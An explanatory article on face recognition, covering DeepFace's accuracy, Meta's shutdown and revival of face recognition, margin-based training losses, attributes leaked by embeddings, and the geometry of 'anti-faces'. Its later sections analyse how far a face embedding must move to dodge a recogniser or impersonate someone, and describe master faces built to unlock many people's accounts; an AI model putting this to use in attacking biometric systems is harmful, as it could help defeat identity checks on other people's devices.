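The benchmark covers only a small part of what people use face recognition for. About 75% of the people in it are men, all are celebrities, and professional photographers took most of the pictures. Each test compares only two photographs, so the results don't measure how often a search of millions of faces would return a stranger. The benchmark's 6,000 pairs are also too few to measure a false match rate of one in 10,000, the setting that NIST suggests for a phone. Accuracy combines false matches and false non-matches in one figure. Nobody in the photographs had designed a look to fool the software, so the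 97.35% accuracy doesn't measure how well DeepFace would handle an anti-face.

DeepFace was less accurate on video. YouTube Faces contains clips of 1,595 of the same celebrities, often blurred or filmed from further away. DeepFace compared 100 random pairs of frames for each pair of clips and averaged the results. It was right 91.4% of the time, or 92.5% after about 100 wrong labels were corrected. The best earlier system had scored 79.7%, so the improvement was much bigger than on the photographs, but the error rate was still about three times as high on video.

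DeepFace was also fast enough for a large website. On one core of an ordinary processor, it took 0.33 seconds to process an image, including 0.05 seconds for alignment and 0.18 for the network.

### What became of face recognition at Facebook

Facebook began using face recognition in 2010 to tag people by name in photographs, according to Nation Thailand's *Facebook is ending its use of facial recognition* (2021). It began adding DeepFace to the service in early 2015. Users in Illinois sued over the tagging feature, arguing that Facebook had collected their face data without the consent that state law requires, and the company settled for $650 million.

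In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut down the tagging system. Pesenti (2021), then Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. Meta said it would delete over a billion templates, the stored face data that the system compared with new photographs. Pesenti cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators as reasons. Ortutay (2021) reported that the concerns included misuse by governments and police.

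The shutdown ended automatic tagging, but Meta planned to keep the DeepFace software, and Pesenti left open the possibility of narrower uses, such as unlocking a device or getting back into a locked account. He acknowledged that blind users would get less information from Facebook's automatic picture descriptions, which had named people in about 4% of photographs and would now give only the number of people.

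Meta started using face recognition on its platforms again in October 2024. Three months earlier, it had agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its collection of biometric data, according to Axios' *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover accounts, spot fake ads* (2024). Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) describes two uses. If Meta suspects that an advertisement misuses a celebrity's picture, it compares the face in the advertisement with the celebrity's profile photographs. People locked out of their accounts can upload a video selfie, which Meta compares with the profile pictures on the account. Both uses are closer to verification than to the old tagging system, because Meta already knows whose face to check for. Meta says it deletes the face data after each comparison. The announcement doesn't name DeepFace or any other recogniser.

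In March 2025, Meta began extending these measures to the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Public figures in the EU and Britain had to opt in to the advertising checks, while Meta had enrolled public figures elsewhere automatically and let them opt out. By September 2025, the checks covered nearly 500,000 public figures. Meta says that in testing, face recognition more than doubled the number of celebrity scam advertisements it caught. User reports of such scams fell by 22% in the first half of 2025, but Meta had also introduced other measures, so face recognition may explain only part of the fall.

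Smart glasses could bring back the broader kind of identification that Meta gave up in 2021. In February, MacRumors (2026) summarised a New York Times report on Meta's plans for a feature called "Name Tag", and quoted the company as "still thinking through options". In June, WIRED found code for the feature in the app that accompanies Meta's glasses. Horne (2026) reported in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that parts of the code had been there since January, though Meta did not appear to have switched the feature on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the code converted faces into biometric signatures and stored unrecognised ones on the user's phone.

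Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's discovery. Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credited public pressure for the removal in *VICTORY*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Meta denied that the timing was related, according to Constantin.

A month later, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still considering face recognition for its glasses. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* that, according to Bosworth, blind people ask for it more than anything else. This is close to the use Pesenti had regretted losing. Bosworth said the glasses would identify only people the wearer knows, with no central database of faces. But a recogniser has to compute an embedding for a stranger's face to tell it from a friend's, so even this limited version would process the faces of passers-by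 who never agreed to it.

Meta announced several new glasses in September 2026, but *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) lists no face recognition feature among the launches. In November, Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* still described Meta as having "explored" the idea. Google, by contrast, prohibits face recognition in apps for its glasses.

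Meta is also back in court in Illinois, where a proposed class action accuses it of illegally taking face data from Facebook and Instagram users to train AI models. *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* (Bott, 2026) reports that Meta asked the judge in November to dismiss the case. Meta argues that the plaintiffs can't show it used their particular photographs, and that owning a financial services subsidiary exempts it from the state's biometric privacy law.

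## How do today's recognisers learn to tell people apart?

DeepFace learned to identify 4,030 people, and its embedding was a by-product of that task. After 2014, researchers found ways to train the embedding directly and gathered much larger collections of faces.

### FaceNet and the triplet loss

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) built *FaceNet* at Google. They objected that training a recogniser like DeepFace doesn't guarantee that its embedding will suit people outside the training set. Their network outputs an embedding of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1, and training compares these embeddings directly.

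Each comparison uses a triplet of photographs: an anchor *a*, a positive *p* showing the same person, and a negative *n* showing someone else. The positive should be closer to the anchor than the negative is, by at least a margin α:

|*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)|² + α < |*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)|²

Here *f* gives the embedding of a photograph, and the bars give the straight-line distance between the tips of two arrows. The triplet loss is the amount by which a triplet misses this target:

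*L* = max(0, |*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)|² − |*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)|² + α)

Schroff and colleagues set α to 0.2. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. In the invented recogniser, Anna's two photographs had a similarity of 0.89, which gives a squared distance of 0.22. The squared distance between Anna's first photograph and Ben's is 0.53. The table adds two more invented strangers, Clara and Dora.

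| Negative | Squared distance from Anna's first photograph | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.53 | 0 |
| Clara | 0.35 | 0.22 − 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.07 |
| Dora | 0.15 | 0.22 − 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.27 |

The triplet with Ben has zero loss, so it doesn't change the network. Many triplets are like this, so drawing them at random would waste much of the training time. The program has to look for hard examples such as Clara and Dora.

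Searching the whole collection for the hardest examples would take too long and turn up many bad or mislabelled photographs, since a picture of Anna labelled "Ben" looks like a very hard negative. The program therefore searched within batches of about 1,800 photographs, which included around 40 of each person. Even there, the hardest negatives could ruin the network early in training by making it give every face the same output. Schroff and colleagues found it helped to use "semi-hard" negatives like Clara's photograph, which is further from Anna's first photograph than Anna's second is, but by less than the margin.

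FaceNet trained on 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people. It scored 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, compared with DeepFace's 97.35%, and 95.1% on the YouTube clips, compared with 91.4%. It used little more than a tight crop around the face, without DeepFace's three-dimensional alignment. Its best threshold on Labeled Faces in the Wild was a squared distance of 1.242, or a cosine similarity of about 0.38. Real thresholds can be much lower than the 0.80 in the invented example.

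### Margins between angles

Other researchers returned to DeepFace's task of naming the people in the training set, but made it stricter. In *SphereFace*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) explain why the ordinary version falls short. If a system only has to recognise people from its training set, each face just has to be nearer to the right person than to anyone else. But most systems have to compare photographs of people they weren't trained on. Ideally, the two least similar photographs of the same person would still be more alike than the two most similar photographs of different people. Idemia's software met this condition in the British test.

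SphereFace and its successors move towards this ideal by adding a margin to the angles between embeddings. The best known is ArcFace. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, derive its loss from ordinary softmax, in which person *k* gets the score

*o*ₖ = *W*ₖ · *x* + *b*ₖ

Here *x* is the embedding, *W*ₖ is the list of weights for that person, and *b*ₖ is a constant. *W*ₖ has as many numbers as the embedding, so it too is an arrow. The derivation has three steps:

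1. Set *b*ₖ to zero. The score is then the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the arrows: *o*ₖ = |*W*ₖ| |*x*| cos θₖ.
2. Fix the length of *W*ₖ at 1 and the length of *x* at a scale *s*, so that only the angle matters: *o*ₖ = *s* cos θₖ. *W*ₖ now serves as a centre for that person's photographs.
3. Add a margin *m* to the angle for the right person, *y*, and leave all the other angles alone.

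Putting these scores into softmax and cross-entropy gives the ArcFace loss:

*L* = −log [ exp(*s* cos(θ_y + *m*)) / ( exp(*s* cos(θ_y + *m*)) + Σ exp(*s* cos θₖ) ) ]

where the sum runs over everyone except the right person.

If the lengths aren't fixed, a network can reduce its loss on easy photographs by making the embedding longer, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *CosFace*. This doesn't help recognition, because cosine similarity ignores length.

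The scale is necessary because cosines only run from −1 to 1. Suppose the training set has 85,000 people and a face sits exactly on its own person's centre, at a right angle to all the others. Without a scale, softmax would give the right person a probability of e/(e + 84,999), or about 0.00003. With a scale of 64, the probability would be almost exactly 1.

Deng and colleagues use *s* = 64 and *m* = 0.5 radians, or about 28.6 degrees. If a photograph lies 60 degrees from its own centre and 70 degrees from the nearest wrong one, then without the margin the right person scores 64 × cos 60° = 32.0 and the wrong one 64 × cos 70° = 21.9. The loss from these two scores alone is about 0.00004, so training would barely move this photograph.

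With the margin, the right person's score is 64 × cos 88.6°, or about 1.5. The wrong person still scores 21.9, so the loss jumps to about 20.4. For the right person's score to return to 32, the photograph has to move to within about 31 degrees of that person's centre. Deng and colleagues report that training photographs start at around 90 degrees from their centres and end at around 30.

The margin exists only during training. Afterwards, the system discards the centres and compares embeddings by their plain cosine similarity.

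SphereFace multiplies the angle by a margin, and CosFace subtracts a margin from the cosine. The table compares the correct person's score under each loss, using a scale of 64 and the margins that worked best in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

| Loss | Right person's score | At 60° | At 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with fixed lengths | 64 cos θ | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| SphereFace | 64 cos(1.35 θ) | 10.0 | 48.7 |
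| CosFace | 64 (cos θ − 0.35) | 9.6 | 33.0 |
| ArcFace | 64 cos(θ + 0.5) | 1.5 | 33.3 |

SphereFace's margin shrinks as the angle shrinks. Wang and colleagues object that this gives the smallest margin to people who look alike, because their centres are close together. The original SphereFace was also hard to train, so its developers had to mix in ordinary softmax to stabilise it. They later published a more stable version in *SphereFace Revived* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) and found it as good as or better than the leading alternatives.

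Deng and colleagues trained the same network with each loss on about half a million photographs of 10,000 people. The last two columns show results from harder tests, one pairing front views with side views and the other pairing photographs taken 30 years apart.

| Loss | Labeled Faces in the Wild | Front and side views | 30 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.08% | 94.39% | 92.33% |
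| Softmax with fixed lengths | 98.56% | 89.79% | 88.72% |
| Triplet | 98.98% | 91.90% | 89.98% |
| SphereFace | 99.11% | 94.38% | 91.70% |
| CosFace | 99.51% | 95.44% | 94.56% |
| ArcFace | 99.53% | 95.56% | 95.15% |

Holding the vector lengths constant made the network worse unless a margin was also added. The triplet loss did worse than ordinary softmax in this comparison, but FaceNet had trained with it on hundreds of times as many pictures. CosFace and ArcFace perform almost equally well, so the evidence for using a margin is much stronger than the evidence for ArcFace's particular kind.

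A larger ArcFace model, trained on 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, scored 95.5% on a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild with large age gaps and 92.1% on one with large differences in pose. Individual people scored 82.3% and 81.2% on the same tests. By 2018, a published recogniser was clearly better than people at these comparisons, whereas the two had been about equal on DeepFace's benchmark.

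### Allowing for poor photographs

Some training photographs are too blurred or dark for anyone to recognise the person, but a margin loss still pulls them towards their centres. The network can then reduce its loss on these photographs only by relying on accidental clues, such as the colour of someone's clothes.

*AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) adjusts the margin to picture quality. It estimates quality from the length of the embedding before the network rescales it, because clear photographs tend to produce longer embeddings. In a sample of 1,534 training photographs, the correlation between this length and a standard quality score was 0.52. The length is therefore a rough guide to quality, but measuring it takes almost no computation.

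AdaFace converts the length into a number *q*, from −1 for the poorest pictures in a batch to 1 for the clearest. The right person's score is

*s* (cos(θ − *mq*) − *m*(1 + *q*))

When *q* is −1, this is ArcFace's formula, and when *q* is 0, it is CosFace's. Varying *q* affects how much each photograph changes the network's weights. Part of this effect depends on how fast the score rises with cos θ. That rate is sin(θ − *mq*)/sin θ times the rate for softmax with fixed lengths. With *m* at 0.4, increasing θ from 60 to 90 degrees lowers this factor from 1.15 to 0.92 for the poorest pictures and raises it from 0.70 to 0.92 for the clearest. Training therefore emphasises hard examples more when the picture is clear and less when it is probably unrecognisable.

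Kim and colleagues tested this on surveillance video by searching for each person among good-quality photographs. The table shows how often the right person was the top match.

| Training collection | ArcFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|
| MS1MV2 | 57.4% | 65.3% |
| WebFace4M | 69.3% | 70.4% |

Switching the loss from ArcFace to AdaFace helped a lot when training on MS1MV2, but only slightly on WebFace4M. Switching the training collection from MS1MV2 to WebFace4M improved ArcFace by 12 points, more than changing the loss did on either collection. WebFace4M has fewer photographs than MS1MV2, but they show about 206,000 people instead of 85,000.

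### Why a recogniser can separate strangers

The network applies the same weights to every face. To bring each person's photographs close to that person's centre, for thousands of people, it has to compute numbers that differ between people but stay fairly steady when the pose or lighting changes. People who weren't in the training data differ from each other in the same ways, so these numbers usually separate them too. A network that trains on only a few people can tell them apart by details peculiar to them.

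If this explanation is right, training on more people should narrow the gap between familiar faces and new ones. Öztürk and Marcel (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* by training 180 recognisers. They trained one for each combination of three network sizes, three margin losses, four training times and five numbers of people, from 1,000 to about 206,000. They measured how tightly each person's embeddings clustered, both for people in the training set and for others from the same collection.

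Familiar people formed clusters that were recognisably different from those of unfamiliar people, but the gap shrank steadily as the number of training people grew. That number affected the gap far more than the size of the network or the choice of loss. It was important to compare people from a single collection, because when the unfamiliar people came from other collections, differences in pose, age or picture quality made the gap look larger than it was.

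In the original ArcFace experiments, Deng and colleagues also measured the angles for strangers, by removing anyone in the test photographs from the training set. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the average photograph lay 28 degrees from the average embedding of the person it showed, while the nearest other person's average was about 67 degrees away. For people in the training set, the figures were 38 and 66 degrees. Labeled Faces in the Wild has only two or three pictures per person on average, so each picture has a large influence on the average it is compared with. The smaller angle for strangers therefore doesn't mean that the network handles them better.

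ArcFace's embedding space also has plenty of room for new people. Each embedding has 512 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity typically differs from 0 by only about 1/√512, or 0.04. Deng and colleagues calculated that nearest neighbours would get closer only slowly as the number of randomly placed people grew from 10,000 to 100 million.

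Embeddings of real faces are less evenly spread than random directions. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) reports ArcFace similarities on a collection of front and side views. Pairs of the same person averaged 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and pairs of different people averaged 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.12. (Similarities can fall below zero because ArcFace's embeddings, unlike DeepFace's, can contain negative numbers.) Strangers' scores vary about three times as much as they would if the directions were random. One likely reason is that strangers can share a sex, age or pose, which embeddings record as well as identity.

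### What else an embedding records

Training rewards a recogniser for telling people apart, but it doesn't require the embedding to discard other information. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) examined this using laser scans of 140 heads, half male and half female, each rendered from five angles under two kinds of light. They ran the 1,400 pictures through a recogniser, then trained linear classifiers, which take weighted sums of the 512 numbers in each embedding, to recover facts about each picture.

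The classifiers got the person's sex right 98.2% of the time and the lighting 95.2% of the time. They estimated the head's direction to within 6.3 degrees on average. The recogniser still separated the 140 people almost perfectly. Its embeddings formed nested groups, divided first by sex, then by person, then by lighting and finally by viewpoint. Identity affected the similarity scores far more than the viewing conditions did.

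This order broke down when Hill and colleagues digitally blended the faces towards an average face. Faces that had lost most of what distinguished them clustered by sex, lighting and viewpoint, with different people mixed together.

In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) looked for 113 attributes in embeddings of ordinary web photographs. They trained a neural network to predict the attributes from FaceNet or ArcFace embeddings, and tested it on people it hadn't trained on. The table shows some results for one collection as balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 50%.

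| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Glasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Blond hair | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| Heavy make-up | 90.1% | 88.7% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Blurred picture | 74.3% | 68.2% |

Terhörst and colleagues count 74 of the 113 attributes as predictable. For 39 of these, accuracy was above 90% on all the pictures. For the other 35, it was that high only on the most confident half of the predictions. Surprisingly, changeable features such as hair colour and glasses were easier to predict than the shape of the nose, which stays much the same from one photograph to the next.

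Some of these figures may overstate what the embedding records. In this collection, the people labelled as wearing make-up were nearly all women, so a program could predict make-up well by recognising women. A poor result is also weak evidence that the information is missing. Terhörst and colleagues could not reliably predict lighting, but Hill and colleagues recovered it easily using two very different laboratory set-ups.

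An attribute can remain in a face embedding even when a linear classifier can no longer detect it. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) predicted sex from ArcFace embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 95.8% using a neural network, but only 65.1% using a linear classifier. After an existing method was used to erase the attribute, the linear classifier did no better than chance, but the neural network still scored 96.0%.

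The paper's method brought the best of several classifiers down to 52.5% or less. The altered embeddings still matched 82.4% of true pairs at a strict threshold, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. Some loss of matching accuracy is unavoidable, because an embedding that identifies someone exactly also reveals anything that follows from their identity, including their sex.

The same argument doesn't apply to attributes that change between photographs. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) reports that forcing a network to unlearn attributes unrelated to identity made it more accurate. Such attributes interfere with matching two pictures of one person, and current recognisers still encode many of them.

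However, an embedding is an incomplete record of a face. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, pictures generated from translated embeddings kept attributes such as glasses, beards and approximate age, but not the finer details of identity. Even a generator built for face embeddings produced faces with an average ArcFace similarity of only 0.24 to the original, about half the figure for two real photographs of the same person.

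### Recognisers in 2026

Many newer recognisers use a transformer, a network that divides the picture into small squares and combines information from each square with information from all the others. DeepFace instead relates distant parts of the face mainly in its last layers. Margin losses work with either design because they depend only on the embedding the network produces.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, chose ten recognisers to represent the current range, of which three are transformers (SwinFace, TransFace and EdgeFace) and seven are convolutional networks. Convolutional networks are the older design but remain standard in research, and both 2026 studies led by Öztürk used them with margin losses. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to conceal identity, name ArcFace as the recogniser that such research uses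 most.

Two of the ten recognisers learned from synthetic (computer-generated) faces. The large collections of real faces mostly come from the web. Kim and colleagues note that MS1MV2 derives from a collection that its creator has withdrawn, and they suspect that most face collections never went through ethical review. Synthetic faces reduce this problem but don't remove it entirely, since an image generator usually has to learn from real faces first.

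Searching a large gallery is harder for a recogniser than comparing two photographs, and wrong labels affect the results more. Deng and colleagues tested ArcFace by searching for 530 people in MegaFace, a gallery of a million pictures, and it ranked the right person first 81.0% of the time. They then checked the collection by hand and found many wrong labels. After they corrected these, ArcFace scored 98.4%.

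Recognisers have steadily improved on harder pictures since then. On IJB-C, which mixes good photographs with poor video, ArcFace missed 4.4% of true pairs in 2018 and AdaFace missed 2.6% in 2022, both at a threshold allowing one false match in 10,000. ArcFace retrained on AdaFace's newer training data missed 2.8%, so most of the improvement again came from the data.

Accuracy still depends heavily on how a picture is taken. In NIST's October 2026 results for commercial software, the median product's miss rate was thirty times as high with pictures from unattended kiosks as with mugshots. Pose is a large part of this. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), an experiment with heavily compressed pictures, side views raised error rates far more than a person's sex or age did. Error rates were slightly but consistently higher for women than for men.

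Differences between groups can be larger in false matches, as the British police software test showed. One possible remedy is to change the training collection. When Deng and colleagues added Asian celebrities to ArcFace's training set, its success rate in searches of 1.58 million pictures rose from 81.0% to 84.8%, though some of that gain may come from training on more people. Öztürk and colleagues instead removed information about sex or ethnicity from the embeddings. This brought the groups' false match rates closer together, but the recogniser then failed more often to match people to their own photographs.

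## Can there be an anti-face for a recogniser?

Harvey's looks targeted a detector. For a recogniser, "anti-face" could mean any of these:

- an image whose embedding is the mathematical opposite of the wearer's
- an image unlike anyone the system has stored
- an image just too unlike the wearer's own stored photograph to match it

Dodging requires only the last of these.

### Anti-faces in perception research

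Psychologists were using "anti-face" for a kind of opposite nine years before Harvey made his first looks. They picture every face as a point in a "face space" with the average face at its centre. *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity* describes a line that runs from a person's face through the average and out the other side. Any face on this line is

face(*k*) = average + *k* × (original − average)

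This is the original face when *k* is 1 and the average face when *k* is 0. Values above 1 give a caricature, and negative values give an anti-face. If John's nose is 4 millimetres longer than average, the nose of his anti-face at *k* = −0.8 is 3.2 millimetres shorter than average, and all his other differences from the average reverse in the same way.

David Leopold, Alice O'Toole, Thomas Vetter and Volker Blanz experimented with such faces in 2001. The University of Siegen's *Aftereffects in Perception of Faces* has a short demonstration. The researchers built their face space from three-dimensional scans of 100 men and 100 women. Participants learned to name four faces, then saw weak versions of them for a fifth of a second each and chose one of the four names. The threshold for recognising a face was about 11% of the way from the average face to the original face. The average face resembled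 none of the four more than the others, so each name had a 25% chance of being chosen.

Looking at an anti-face for five seconds changed these results. After seeing anti-John, for example, people tended to see John in the average face. Across the four faces, participants gave the average face the matching name more than 60% of the time. Most of them had practised for many hours, but eight newcomers with less than an hour's exposure gave the matching name 45% of the time. Looking at the average face first had little effect, so looking at just any face beforehand was not enough to produce the result.

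The aftereffect suggests that the brain stores each face as a deviation from an average. *Visual adaptation and face perception* describes a version of this theory in which the direction of the deviation determines a face's individual character and the length determines how strong that character is. Cosine similarity also depends on direction, but it ignores length and measures direction from zero rather than from an average face.

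However, Ross and Palmeri (2016), in *The Importance of Formalizing Computational Models of Face Adaptation Aftereffects*, simulated the experiment and found that a model that stored only individual faces, and no average, could produce the same aftereffect. The model also reproduced a later finding that the aftereffect is stronger along the line through the average than along a line to another, equally different face. By contrast, a study in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts* found that looking at the average face narrowed the range of faces that people took for the average. The researchers concluded that part of the visual system is tuned to the average.

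None of this would help someone hide from a recogniser. This kind of anti-face looks like an ordinary person, so wearing one would mean changing the shape of the whole face. The aftereffect also depends on what the viewer has just seen, whereas a recogniser with fixed weights computes each embedding from a single image.

Opposite faces may not look especially different. In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, Jozwik, O’Keeffe and colleagues (2022) asked 26 people to arrange 232 pairs of computer-generated faces on a large touchscreen by how different the two faces in each pair looked. The pairs varied in the faces' angles around the average face and distances from it. The distance between two faces predicted the judgments well. It made little difference whether the faces lay on opposite sides of the average, although Jozwik and colleagues say that Blanz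 (2000), in *On the other side of the mean*, had reported a larger effect. Beyond a certain distance, all pairs looked about equally different.

Jozwik and colleagues also compared 16 ways of calculating the difference between two faces. A neural network trained to recognise faces predicted people's judgments best, though several other methods came close. This suggests that to a recogniser, as to people, an opposite face is one of many very different faces. The study didn't test this directly, because it measured degrees of difference and not whether a system would declare a match.

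*Antifaces*, by Keren, Osadchy and Gotsman (2001), uses the word in another sense, for smooth patterns that help software find faces or other objects. The software multiplies a pattern by a picture, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. Faces give a total near zero, while most other pictures give a large positive or negative total, so the software can reject them. It applies several patterns in turn, much like the Viola-Jones cascade. These antifaces speed up detection, which Harvey's were meant to prevent.

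### Can an embedding have an opposite?

Two DeepFace embeddings can't point in opposite directions, because they contain no negative numbers. They are also unlikely to be at right angles, since that would require every position to be zero in at least one of them. If about 1,000 of the 4,096 numbers in each embedding were above zero, at random positions, about 250 positions would be above zero in both.

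Reflecting a DeepFace embedding through the average doesn't work either. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0.20 for one person and 0.05 on average. The reflected value would be 2 × 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.10, which the network can't produce.

ArcFace's embeddings can contain negative numbers, so reversing every sign gives a valid list of numbers with a similarity of −1 to the original. In the collection where ArcFace gave strangers an average similarity of 0.08, reflecting an embedding through the average instead would typically give a similarity of 2 × 0.08 − 1 = −0.84, an angle of about 147 degrees. That similarity is more than seven standard deviations below the average for strangers, and there may be no photograph of a face that produces the reflected embedding.

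An opposite face would have no practical advantage. If the threshold is 0.3, the system returns "no match" whether the similarity is 0.29, 0 or −0.84.

### A face unlike anyone's

Someone whose photograph isn't in a gallery is normally unlike everyone in it. If ArcFace's embeddings pointed in random directions, the chance that two strangers' similarity reached 0.3 would be less than one in a hundred billion, so a newcomer would almost certainly match nobody in a gallery of a million.

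*A secure and private ensemble matcher using multi-vault obfuscated templates* (2024) found that similarities between different people from the same collection were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, while similarities between those stored faces and random computer-generated ones were mostly between −0.25 and 0.25. The paper suggests that faces within one collection have more in common. With a threshold of 0.3, some strangers from the same collection would therefore match each other, while the generated faces would rarely match anyone.

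A look that matches nobody hides the wearer's name, but the system still computes an embedding for it. If the system's owner stores that embedding, the wearer may match it the next time they wear the same look. Wearing a striking design every day could therefore make someone easier to follow, even if the system never identifies them by name.

### How far do dodging and impersonation have to move?

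Suppose that Emma's face at the door has a similarity of 0.7 to her stored photograph, and that the threshold is 0.3, which is plausible for a recogniser like ArcFace. *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025), for example, kept synthetic faces as separate people only if their similarity was below 0.3.

Emma could try to dodge recognition or impersonate Felix, whose stored embedding is at a right angle to both of hers. The inverse cosine converts each similarity into an angle.

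| Aim | Angle at the start | Angle at the threshold | Smallest turn needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging: move away from Emma's stored photograph | 45.6° | 72.5° | 27.0° |
| Impersonation: move towards Felix's stored photograph | 90.0° | 72.5° | 17.5° |

Impersonation looks easier by this measure, but the table doesn't show how many directions would work. Suppose a change to Emma's appearance turns her embedding by an angle φ in a random direction. That direction will be nearly perpendicular to both stored embeddings, so her similarity to her own photograph becomes about 0.7 × cos φ, which falls below 0.3 once φ exceeds about 65 degrees. A random change can therefore let her dodge recognition, but it requires a much larger angle than the 27 degrees of the most direct route.

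Her similarity to Felix would still be close to zero, however far her embedding turned in that random direction. To impersonate him, she has to turn her embedding towards his. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* also argues that dodging should in theory need smaller changes to the face than impersonation, because the system can mistake the wearer for anyone.

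Angles also don't measure effort, because Emma can change her embedding only by changing her appearance. A pattern that people hardly notice might turn the embedding a long way, while a new haircut might barely move it. Some turns may be impossible whatever she wears. The turn she needs also depends on the target. If Felix already looked enough like her for their embeddings to have a similarity of 0.2, she would need to turn hers by only about 6 degrees.

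Impersonating someone doesn't necessarily hide the impersonator. If Emma turns her embedding 17.5 degrees straight towards Felix's, her similarity to him reaches the threshold of 0.3. Her similarity to her own photograph falls only to 0.7 × cos 17.5°, or about 0.67, so the system would match her to both people. To stop matching herself this way, she would have to turn it about 65 degrees in total.

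Such double matches are possible for almost any two people. An embedding halfway between theirs is equally similar to both. At a similarity threshold of 0.3, it matches both people unless their similarity to each other is below 2 × 0.3² − 1 = −0.82, which is far lower than the similarity between real strangers.

In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found unaltered photographs that matched two different people. They also tested images that an earlier method had altered for impersonation. In black-box tests, most of those that succeeded also still matched the attacker. An experiment that measures only impersonation therefore can't show that an attacker would escape recognition.

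### One look, different results

Whether an image is an anti-face depends on the person, the model and the threshold. If a recogniser *f* has stored embeddings *s*₁ to *s*ₙ for someone, an image *x* of that person is an anti-face when

cos(*f*(*x*), *s*ᵢ) < threshold, for every *i* from 1 to *n*

A person with ten stored photographs has to stay below the match threshold for all ten, so a look that avoids a match with one old passport photograph might still match another in a larger set.

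Biometric systems often fail to match some people, whom researchers who study biometric errors call "goats". A goat's ordinary face may already be close to the threshold, so a small change could be enough to prevent a match. "Sheep", who match well to themselves and poorly to others, would need a larger change.

Thresholds vary widely between recognisers. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) used 500 photographs to find the thresholds at which four recognisers would match 1% of pairs showing different people. The table applies these thresholds to Emma and assumes that her starting similarities are the same in every model, though in reality they would vary too.

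| Recogniser | Threshold | Smallest turn for dodging | Smallest turn for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.179 | 34.1° | 10.3° |
| IRSE50 | 0.271 | 28.7° | 15.7° |
| MobileFace | 0.288 | 27.7° | 16.7° |
| FaceNet | 0.467 | 16.6° | 27.8° |

A look that lowers Emma's similarity to 0.35 would dodge FaceNet but none of the others.

Different models can also give the same two faces different similarity scores. *SIG* (2024) reports similarities between different computer-generated people on a scale where 0.5 means the two face vectors are at a right angle. For faces generated to look African, ArcFace gave scores above 0.6, while another recogniser, GhostFaceNet, gave scores around 0.5.

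A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier and dodging look harder than they are. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that researchers had been copying the same four thresholds from paper to paper since 2021. With aligned faces, these thresholds gave roughly the intended false match rate of 1%. But many of the papers used whole photographs, for which the thresholds were too low and gave rates of 2.3% to 5.4%. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two published impersonation methods with corrected thresholds, the success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

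### Master faces

Unlike an anti-face, which fails to match one person, a "master face" is an image made to match many people. Someone with a good master face could use it to try to unlock a stranger's phone without knowing what the owner looks like. Researchers also call this a wolf attack, after "wolf", their term for a person who easily passes for others.

In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf used a program that generates realistic faces to search for such images, favouring those that matched the most people in Labeled Faces in the Wild. Wolf had also helped develop DeepFace. In some cases, one face matched more than 20% of the people, and sets of nine matched 40% to 60%. The threshold allowed one false match in 1,000 comparisons, so an ordinary stranger's photograph would match only about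 0.1%.

A 2022 follow-up, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, extended the work to six recognisers for ordinary photographs and two for 3D scans. One 3D master face matched more than 32% of the people in a collection of scans.

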